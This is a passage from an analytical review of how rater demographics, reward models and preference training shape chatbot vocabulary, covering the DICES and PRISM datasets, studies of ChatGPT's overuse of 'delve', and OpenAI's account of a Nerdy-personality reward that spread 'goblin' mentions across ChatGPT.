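If the developer has recorded the raters' ages, it can easily tell the two cases apart, because approval within each age group stays the same in the first case and falls among under-25s in the second. The developer can also combine the groups' ratings in fixed proportions, such as 30% and 70%, whatever the actual mix of raters that month. This works less well when a group has few raters, because each one then has a large effect on the result.

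Quality control can change the mix of raters in a pool, as hiring can. When Aroyo and colleagues removed careless raters from DICES, they dropped 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers are small, and the researchers had reasonable grounds for removing people, such as implausibly fast answers. Still, a developer who tightened such a filter between two rounds of labelling could change which groups the ratings come from.

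### What datasets disclose about their raters

Published datasets vary widely in how much they disclose about their raters. DICES gives each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity, and its set of 350 conversations also includes a time stamp for every response. PRISM links ratings to individual profiles under pseudonyms. Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences does not separate judgements by rater. According to Zhang and colleagues, it had 115 raters, and 28 of them supplied most of the labels. The pool could therefore change considerably if a few of those 28 left.

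Researchers also record different rater traits, which makes datasets hard to compare. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed gender and age in four datasets, race in three of them, and country in only one.

A common format for documenting datasets could help. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for rater demographics and uses DICES as an example. But if the share of under-25s fell from 30% to 10% halfway through a project, a single description of the whole pool would not show it. To show such changes, developers would have to publish the make-up of the pool for each batch of labels, along with any changes to recruitment or quality checks. The disclosures above concern research datasets and don't show who rates answers for today's commercial assistants.

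### Quotas, group-specific models and keeping disagreement

A quota that held under-25s at 30% would prevent the flip in the example, but it is hard to know which traits need quotas. For the DICES conversations, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend prioritising ethnicity and gender over age, but for offensive posts they found that region and age mattered. Quotas are also hard to fill. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal age groups but reported ending up with 49 members of Generation Z and 27 people from the oldest group. Even when a quota is filled, a few members of a community may not represent its views, as the reclaimed slurs show.

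Even a perfectly balanced pool of raters can only choose among the answers it sees. When Zhang and colleagues had language models write sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values and 30% one with survival values. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values at once raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Finetuning models to favour each value barely worked with the usual answers, but models finetuned on the more diverse sets beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. A judge model supplied both the preferences and the verdicts, so the experiment shows the effect of the choice of answers, not the preferences of any real group. It does suggest that raters' reactions to a word won't be recorded if all the answers contain it or none do.

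Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each group. In the example, a model for under-25s would learn their 70% approval regardless of their share of the pool. But groups are not very uniform, and *Beyond Consensus* cites work in which adding demographics to models of raters' labels brought limited gains. Each model would also have fewer labels to learn from, and the developer would need to know which group a user belongs to. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for moderation because it would support surveillance, and a chatbot that guessed its users' identities would raise a similar concern.

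Some researchers therefore model individual raters. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares several ways to represent a rater, including demographics, examples of the person's past ratings and a written description of their values. Modelling individuals fits the evidence that people differ widely within groups, but it requires many judgements from each person. The median rater made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM.

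The remaining option is to store every rater's label instead of only the majority's. For the lynching conversation, the majority label is "unsafe", while the individual labels show that most White raters did not choose it. Community Alignment also includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons, which could reveal that a particular word put someone off. The main drawback is the cost of collecting so many ratings per conversation. The 104 raters in DICES produced 36,400 ratings of 350 conversations, enough to give 7,280 conversations five ratings each. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that sincere disagreement is hard to separate from carelessness or a badly designed task. An ordinary reward model must still give each answer one score, so someone has to decide how much weight each group's opinion gets.

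Prabhakaran and colleagues propose a cheaper compromise, in which a broad pool of raters labels a small sample first and the developer uses the results to decide whom to recruit for the rest. As connotations change, different traits might begin to divide raters, so the developer would have to repeat the broad sample from time to time. If the developer already collects individual labels and basic demographics, keeping them for the other batches would cost little and make it possible to correct later for changes in the rater pool.

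## The word "delve" and the taste of paid raters

By early 2024, people had noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than human writers did. It also used "intricate", "underscore" and other words unusually often. One explanation is that the people paid to rate chatbots' answers slightly preferred those words and training magnified the preference. Two experiments have tested raters' preferences, each at a single date. Other studies follow the words over several years, but they measure how often the words appear, not what readers think of them.

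### Twenty-one overused words

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) compared abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, to find words that had become more common. They set aside words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", which left 50 whose rise they could not explain. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, write new versions of about 10,000 abstracts from 2020. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. "Delves" had risen from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words in PubMed, and ChatGPT used it 183 times per million.

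ChatGPT probably did not copy this habit from its pretraining text. The 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, although OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what text it used. Juzek and Ward also measured how unpredictable abstracts were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly more unpredictable than human ones to the base model (1.63 against 1.62), but less so to the chat version (0.89 against 1.05), which Meta had trained on example conversations and human feedback. This is consistent with raters having promoted the words, but ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways that could produce the same result.

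### A first test with raters in India

To test the raters' role directly, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT had written both, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. The experiment had 30 such pairs, plus control pairs in which neither abstract contained any of the words.

Across the 30 pairs, participants chose the abstracts without the overused words slightly more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In the 15 pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence of one abstract, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, significantly more than chance would predict from the control pairs (p = 0.023). In the remaining 15 pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

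Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to distrust "delve". This is possible because their word list used data from May 2024, after the word had become notorious online. However, the comparison was exploratory and rested on only 607 ratings. Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words also made some abstracts worse. One abstract in a "delve" pair ends by claiming that the findings "surpass previous knowledge", which a reader might dislike whatever they think of "delve". But ChatGPT had to use the listed words in both groups of pairs, so this problem does not easily explain why only the "delve" pairs showed a clear preference.

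### Llama before and after preference training

For their second study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that preference training might have promoted. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B and had each version continue the text. One was the base model. The other was the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had also trained on preference pairs. Each word received a score based on how much more often the second version used it:

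score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_after − f_before) / f_before,

where f is the word's number of occurrences per million words. The score is thus the percentage increase divided by 1,000, and an abstract's score is the sum over all its words.

"Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million, an increase of about 2,800%, so it scores 2.8. "Revolutionize" rose by 1,160% and scores 1.16, while "of" rose by 2% and scores 0.002. An abstract that contains "underscore" once, "revolutionize" once and "of" five times, with no other scoring words, gets 2.8 + 1.16 + 0.01, or about 4.0.

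Scoring words by their relative increase gives rare words a lot of influence. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million and scores 8.3. "Radar" scores 2.6, almost as much as "underscore", because several of the abstracts happened to be about radar and the base model rarely repeated the word. Such accidents are a minority, and they would tend to hide a preference among raters more than create one.

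The comparison does not isolate preference training, since Meta also taught the second version to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward consider these steps unlikely causes because nobody has linked them to overused words. A cleaner test would compare copies of one model saved immediately before and after preference training. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) does this for the phrase "rather than" in Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Raters behind open preference datasets favoured answers with the phrase, but Tülu 3 used it no more often after preference training than before, so models do not always pick up raters' preferences.

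### Four hundred recruits and a small preference

The second experiment did not force words into the text. Llama wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and Juzek and Ward picked the highest- and lowest-scoring abstract in each set. They kept the 30 pairs with similar lengths and the largest differences in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. Because of the backlash against "delve", the researchers had first removed every abstract containing any of the 21 words from their earlier study, including "delve" and "underscore". The experiment therefore tests the general explanation but provides no evidence about either word.

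Companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so the researchers recruited 400 people from those where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded 187 participants (47%), 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering implausibly fast and 11 for completing too few items. This left 4,039 ratings out of a possible 8,000.

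Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test found this significantly different from an even split (p < 0.01), but the test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated about 19 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and pairs, and reported z = 33.2, but that figure compares 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%. Dividing 52.4 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result 1.5 standard errors above 50%, short of the usual threshold of about two. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence of a preference, but weaker evidence than the chi-square test implies.

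The preference also reversed in pairs whose high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced". Participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the high-scoring abstract in the other pairs. These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards and suggest that "nuanced" may have put people off, as "delve" had. The scoring may also have contributed. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average high-scoring abstract's total, so some abstracts may have been included because of that one word. This could explain why participants didn't prefer the high-scoring abstracts in those pairs, but not why they chose them less than half the time.

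Even if the 52.4% preference is real, it might be too small to explain the overuse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096. Llama used "reliance", which was not among the 21 excluded words, 33 times as often after training as before. For a gap of 0.096 to produce that increase, β (the strength of the reward's influence) would have to be about 36, even if "reliance" were the only reason people preferred an abstract. But the abstracts differed in several words, so each word's share of the gap was probably smaller.

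### Did "delve" come from African English?

The best-known version of the rater explanation attributes "delve" to where the raters live. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He suggested that ChatGPT had learned to write slightly like an African because companies hired cheap labour in Africa to train chatbots. Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, also attributed the word to Nigerian annotators in a LinkedIn post the same day. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes both men and argues that they treat African English as a deviation from a proper standard.

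Two checks of how often the words are used do not support the hypothesis. In a large collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the countries where it was most common. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. In their second study, they still call the idea speculation that later work has not substantiated.

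However, neither check rules it out. Most national samples in the International Corpus of English have only about a million words. "Delve" occurred about twice per million words in a large collection of mostly news text, so a national sample might contain two examples or none. A difference between countries could easily be due to chance. The news collection is much larger, but Hern's claim was about business English. The collection also runs from 2010 to the present, so its national totals include text written with ChatGPT.

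A difference in frequency would not be enough. Companies would also need to have hired raters in those countries for this kind of work, and they rarely disclose who their raters are. The raters would then have to prefer answers containing the word. It isn't safe to assume they would, because "delve into" is common in Indian news, but the Indian participants tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve".

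The 400 recruits' choices do not settle the question either. The recruits never saw "delve", and the study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Readers in those countries might have the same slight preference for the high-scoring abstracts. A direct test would show one set of pairs, including some with "delve", to otherwise similar raters from several countries.

### Age and hurried rating

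Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. The first is that chatbots may have picked up younger people's vocabulary and sped up its spread. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The participants in both experiments were about 30 on average, and neither experiment included an older group for comparison.

The second explanation is that raters are in a hurry. Someone skimming an unfamiliar text may take words such as "intricate" as a sign of quality because that is quicker than judging the content. If so, the preference would come more from working conditions than from dialect, and people anywhere might show it under the same pressure.

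Real raters are often poorly paid and under time pressure, while both experiments paid $15 an hour and excluded people or ratings that were too fast. If hurry causes the preference, those exclusions removed some of the most relevant participants, and the 52.4% may be too low. But many of the fastest participants were probably clicking at random, so including them could equally have moved the result towards 50%. A better experiment would randomly assign attentive raters to a short or long time limit and test whether the short limit increased their preference for the favoured words.

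### How "delve" became a sign of ChatGPT

The investor Paul Graham helped make the association famous. On 7 April 2024, he posted that he had received an email proposing a new project and then noticed it used the word "delve". He said he disliked the word, but his point was that it showed ChatGPT had written the text. The post had more than 17 million views, according to Ugwuanyi.

Many Nigerians objected. One wrote that Nigerians had used most of these supposedly AI-generated words in formal writing before AI, and others pointed out that African students already face suspicion of cheating. These readers had learned "delve" at school as ordinary formal English. The word's new association with AI therefore spread unevenly, and where it did spread, it could harm people who had always used the word.

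Graham's inference had some statistical basis. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the use of "delve" in academic writing rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of biomedical papers containing "delve" that also contained "underscore" rose from 1.3% to 59.3%. The only obvious reason for the two words to appear together so often is that the same software tends to produce both.

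A 1,360% increase means "delve" was about 15 times as common in 2024 as in 2022. If people kept using the word on their own at the 2022 rate, about one use in 15 in 2024 was unrelated to ChatGPT. That is an average over all academic authors, and the chance of a false accusation would be higher for someone from a community where "delve" was already common.

### Did writers start avoiding it?

Once people treated "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, authors had a reason to remove it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in 1.3 million abstracts posted to a large preprint server from 2018 to 2024. The frequency of "delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers and social media users pointed them out. The frequency of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept rising.

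Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop. They conclude that authors kept using chatbots but edited out the notorious words or chose outputs without them.

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, reach a different conclusion from the full text of 14,262 papers at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The table shows occurrences per 10,000 words, counting all forms of each word:

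| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Researchers had publicly named both words as signs of AI writing, but only "delve" declined. Kosch and colleagues therefore think it more likely that newer models stopped producing some of the words than that authors avoided them.

An appendix to the first study by Juzek and Ward lends this some support. When they repeated their test with GPT-4o mini, a newer model, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 occurrences per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. These changes match the direction of those in the CHI papers. They could result from deliberate correction by OpenAI, raters reacting against overused words, or the test itself, since both models worked from summaries written by GPT-3.5.

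The drop in April 2024 came too early for GPT-4o to have caused it, so avoidance by authors better explains the start of the decline. Changes in the models better explain the continued rise of "underscore". The CHI figures are consistent with Geng and Trotta's timing, since annual data can't show the month of the turning point. Authors may also have avoided only the most notorious words, in which case "delve" would have fallen first even if the models had not changed.

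### Dashes, "rather than" and other signs

The long dash, or em dash, has acquired a similar reputation. Most keyboards have no key for it, so typing one takes people some effort, while a language model can produce it as easily as a comma. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that it has become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for press releases from the US Congress. Kosch and colleagues found that in CHI papers, dashes of all kinds between words rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. The increase covers a single year, and changes in how the publisher produces the papers could account for part of it. But if it is real, the dash's bad reputation was not enough to make authors remove it.

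Readers agree on few other signs. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 students in Vermont and collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as AI-generated. The em dash was one of the few features the students hardly contradicted each other about. They disagreed about whether AI writing was flowery or plain, and about whether mistakes or the absence of mistakes gave it away. Most students thought it neutral and unemotional, whereas Wikipedia editors complained of enthusiasm and promotional language. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often call a text AI-generated when its style seems wrong for the setting.

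The Wikipedia data cover two years, but they are a poor record of how reactions changed. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of stated reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%. Many editors had begun to link to a shared list of signs or a noticeboard instead of writing out their reasons, so the drop does not necessarily mean that editors had stopped noticing such features. Three editors also placed about 70% of the flags, so the figures depend heavily on their habits.

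In online book reviews, "AI-generated" has become a general insult for formulaic writing, whether or not a machine wrote the book, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). A reader who complains that a text sounds like ChatGPT may therefore be objecting to clichés they disliked long before chatbots existed.

The study of "rather than" comes closest to separating a new reaction from an old one. Zamaraeva and colleagues found the phrase about seven times as often in language technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which paper each came from. They judged almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses.

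These readers' reaction to "rather than" evidently depended on how it was used. If the phrase had acquired a bad connotation everywhere, the older uses should have annoyed them too. The annoying uses tended to be more disparaging about the rejected alternative, and coders more often judged that no competent researcher would defend it. The evidence is limited because both readers co-wrote the study, expected the newer uses to be more annoying and seldom agreed on which ones were. They also saw the neighbouring sentences, so the general style of the passage could have influenced them.

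Zamaraeva and colleagues also report that open reward models favour sentences with a "rather than" clause. This could mean that the preferences behind those models are out of date. Repetition could also matter, because readers who find one such sentence precise may be irritated by the thirtieth, while a rater or reward model usually assesses one answer at a time. The phrase could therefore score well and still irritate readers, even if its connotations had never changed.

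### Is this connotation drift?

"Delve" probably meets the strict definition of connotation drift for some readers. A word's connotation includes its association with a kind of writer, and by April 2024 Graham and many others took "delve" as a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Nobody could have made that association before ChatGPT existed.

It is much less certain that readers came to like "delve" less. No study has shown the same texts to matched groups of raters before and after spring 2024. The Indian participants rejected abstracts that opened with "delve", but they might have done so in 2021 as well. Graham said he disliked the word but didn't say when he started to dislike it. The word's decline in academic abstracts suggests that authors expected readers to react badly, which is only indirect evidence that readers did.

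Old preference datasets could help fill this gap. If one from before ChatGPT's release contains enough pairs in which only one answer uses "delve", researchers could show those pairs to new raters with backgrounds similar to the original raters' and the same instructions. They would also need pairs with an equally formal word that never became notorious, in case raters had grown tired of formal writing in general. If preference for the "delve" answers fell more than preference for the answers with the other word, that would be good evidence of drift. The researchers would have to analyse Nigerian and American raters separately, because the two groups may have learned different things about the word.

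## Goblins in OpenAI's models

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often, mostly in metaphors. Outsiders could only guess why ChatGPT overused "delve", but OpenAI could inspect the rewards behind the goblin habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style. Its figures track the use of a few words across several versions of ChatGPT over about six months. They do not show whether anyone's reaction to the words changed, so the case is evidence of how a reward can spread a word, not of connotation drift.

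### From a verbal tic to a reward

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

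Mentions of goblins rose much further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most of them came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, one of the personalities users could choose. Each personality worked through a system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation). The Nerdy prompt described a playful, wise mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

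The investigators then looked at the rewards. During reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same task, and one or more reward signals score them. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the investigators compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In its simplest form, the comparison is

uplift = average score with the word − average score without it.

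If two outputs with "goblin" score 0.8 and 0.7 and the other outputs for that task average 0.65, the uplift is 0.10. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might call for goblins and also earn high scores for other reasons. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving the creature words a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

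OpenAI does not report how many datasets there were or how large the uplift was. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with a positive uplift in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent and positive and negative results were equally likely, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with that few datasets.

It is less clear that the reward favoured the words themselves. An output that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness. This may matter little for the result, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, along with whatever words they contain. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) also showed that a reward model can learn to favour an irrelevant word that happened to appear in better answers. The paper's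 reward model scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content.

A stricter test would rewrite each output without the goblin and score both versions. But the rewriting may also change other things, such as the grammar, and those changes could affect the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *RATE* by rewriting twice. Applied to goblins, a language model would remove the goblin from an answer, then put one back into the rewritten version. The researcher would compare the scores of the two rewrites, since both have been through the rewriting model.

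### Could it have been an internet trend?

People online also call themselves and each other goblins, so ChatGPT might simply have picked up a fashion. OpenAI's argument against this is that a broad trend should have spread more evenly across personalities. Figures from OpenAI's chart, reported in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, show how uneven the rise was between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

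| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

This is good evidence against a trend that affects all kinds of writing, but slang rarely spreads that widely. If goblins had become popular in joking, casual posts, ChatGPT would mention them mainly when asked to joke, and hardly at all in a professional tone. The order in the table roughly fits that pattern. We would also expect this order if a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt spread most easily to similar personalities, so the test does little to distinguish the two explanations.

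Some evidence suggests that the habit began before GPT-5.1. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (Ace Linguist, 2026) reports a search of the blogger's old chats, which found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from November 2024 and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025. The blogger suspects that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit slang, and never saw them in Codex, perhaps because the blogger always addressed it in an authoritative voice. One person's chats cannot show how common the words were, but they do suggest that ChatGPT already used them in casual conversation. OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier.

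OpenAI's records from training are stronger evidence than the comparison of personalities. The investigators found that the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often as training went on. The pretraining text was already fixed by that stage, so a new online trend could not have caused the rise. A trend could still explain why the model first mentioned goblins, which the reward then made more common.

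It is unclear why a reward for nerdy playfulness favoured these creatures. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from human ratings, written criteria or both. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post by the writer Scott Alexander, published shortly before OpenAI's account, in which he guessed that a couple of raters must have been very fond of goblin imagery. A commenter there pointed out that fantasy creatures have long been part of programmers' humour, and another quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome gathers the characters a user types. If the model that gave the scores had learned this association in pretraining, it could have treated a goblin as a sign of nerdiness without any rater liking goblins. OpenAI's account does not include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

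### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the same weights produce every personality, so training one can change answers under other prompts. OpenAI's investigators found that as creature mentions rose in samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, and concluded that the habit had transferred.

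That conclusion is plausible, but the production figures don't fit it well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold under Nerdy and by less than two thirds under Default. This discrepancy may arise because the two comparisons cover different conversations and stages of training. The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblin mentions still spread, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

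A second route goes through training data. OpenAI describes it as a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers.
5. The model trained on them produces the word more readily.

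When a model is trained on its own outputs, the word becomes more common if the selection of those outputs favours it. With a random sample, the new model would, on average, use the word about as often as before. But if 2% of outputs mention goblins and 3% of the selected ones do, the next model starts at around 3%, and another round of the same selection raises that to about 4.5%. Reusing outputs can also carry a habit from one setting to another, for example if outputs written under the Nerdy prompt become training examples without that prompt. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but it does not estimate how much they contributed.

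In an independent experiment, how far the goblin habit spread depended on the system prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin, always under one system prompt, and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed there, and goblins were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others on average. The habit spread much more widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". In the smaller model, 56% of answers then mentioned a goblin under the training prompt and 39% did under other prompts.

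Earlier training changed the result. The table gives average rates for three specific training prompts:

| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The high rate in the last row comes partly from the first stage, which had already taught the model to mention goblins under every prompt. But the second stage raised the rate from 46.4% to 68.0%, even though it used only the specific prompt and the same training on its own had almost no effect under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences answers under every prompt. They argue that training spreads more widely when the training prompt evokes a persona close to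 the default, and that earlier training can bring the two closer together.

Chats from 2024 and 2025 hint that ChatGPT already had a mild goblin habit without the Nerdy prompt. If so, this could help explain why rewarding the habit under that prompt also affected responses without it. But the experiment trained small models by imitation, whereas OpenAI trained much larger models with a reward. The experiment shows that such a habit can either stay limited to one prompt or spread to others, but not which factors mattered in ChatGPT.

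### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. Choosing which words to filter took some judgement. The investigators counted raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same pattern, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

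Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, which OpenAI attributes to retiring the Nerdy personality. The drop is weak evidence that the model itself had improved, because total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds with no change to the weights if Nerdy's former users had seen them at the average rate for the other personalities.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According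 to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, it appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had made public before explaining the instruction.

An instruction only suppresses the habit while it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Retraining with a penalty might work better. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. Goblins then appeared in under 5% of answers under other prompts, down from 39%, but still in around 60% under the training prompt. This penalty would have confined the goblins to the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI would still have needed the other fixes to remove them there.

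Outside checks support the rise in goblin mentions more clearly than its cause. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, confirmed the rise with a plot of its own traffic, where OpenAI's instruction was not used. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports about an hour of testing GPT models with short questions, which turned up few goblins. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* took such results as evidence against an effect of human feedback, shortly before OpenAI's account appeared. A test that asks for single words can evidently miss a habit that shows up in metaphors during casual conversation.

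In a September 2026 note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI returned to the wider problem of stock wording. The note uses side-by-side examples, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). That review found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so it is hard to judge from outside whether habits like this one have become rarer.

### Finding a word that nobody suspects

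The comparison of rewards worked because a researcher had already noticed goblins. The investigators started with two words and searched for a reward that favoured them. To find an unsuspected word, they would have to start with a reward and calculate the uplift for every word in the outputs. With 50,000 words and the usual 5% threshold, about 2,500 would pass by chance, so they would need a much stricter threshold and a second test on new outputs.

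A month before the goblin account, OpenAI had published a tool for examining what a reward model favors without first suspecting a particular feature. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write grading criteria. A judge model applies the criteria to pairs of answers, and the language model earns a higher reward the more closely the results match the reward model's preferences. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users, the criteria favored concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. Judgments based on the criteria matched the reward model's preferences on about 76% of new pairs. However, the tool writes one set of criteria for a whole domain, which is probably too coarse to reveal a preference for goblins. The criteria might show only a preference for creative phrasing.

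Other tools also tend to find broad features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six possible biases from 50 scored pairs, including a preference for polished or prestigious language. *UNMASK* (2026) recovered known biases from reward-model test data without those biases being specified in advance, but most concerned length and formatting. The exhaustive token search by Christian and colleagues covers individual words, but it could miss a reward for goblins in metaphors.

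Users' reactions can also reveal possible problems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. In one case, the assistant ended almost every message with the same offer for eight turns, until the user told it to stop. Each offer was harmless by itself. This method would miss a mention of a goblin that the user found charming, and OpenAI says a single mention could be charming.

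For individual words, comparing a model's writing with people's is a more promising starting point. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks the words that models overuse relative to human text, without a list prepared in advance. It does not examine rewards, but a developer could run OpenAI's comparison on the top words. The developer would need to do this separately for each personality, because Nerdy gave only one in 40 of ChatGPT's responses, and a habit confined to those could easily go unnoticed when all responses are combined.

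## What changes when a judge model is replaced

A new judge model can lower a word's score even if nobody's reaction to the word has changed. Most of the studies below compare different judges at one date. Two compare successive versions of the same judge, and the last follows a single scoring tool for more than two years. In those comparisons the texts stayed the same, so any change in score came from the scorer.

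### Biases that differ from judge to judge

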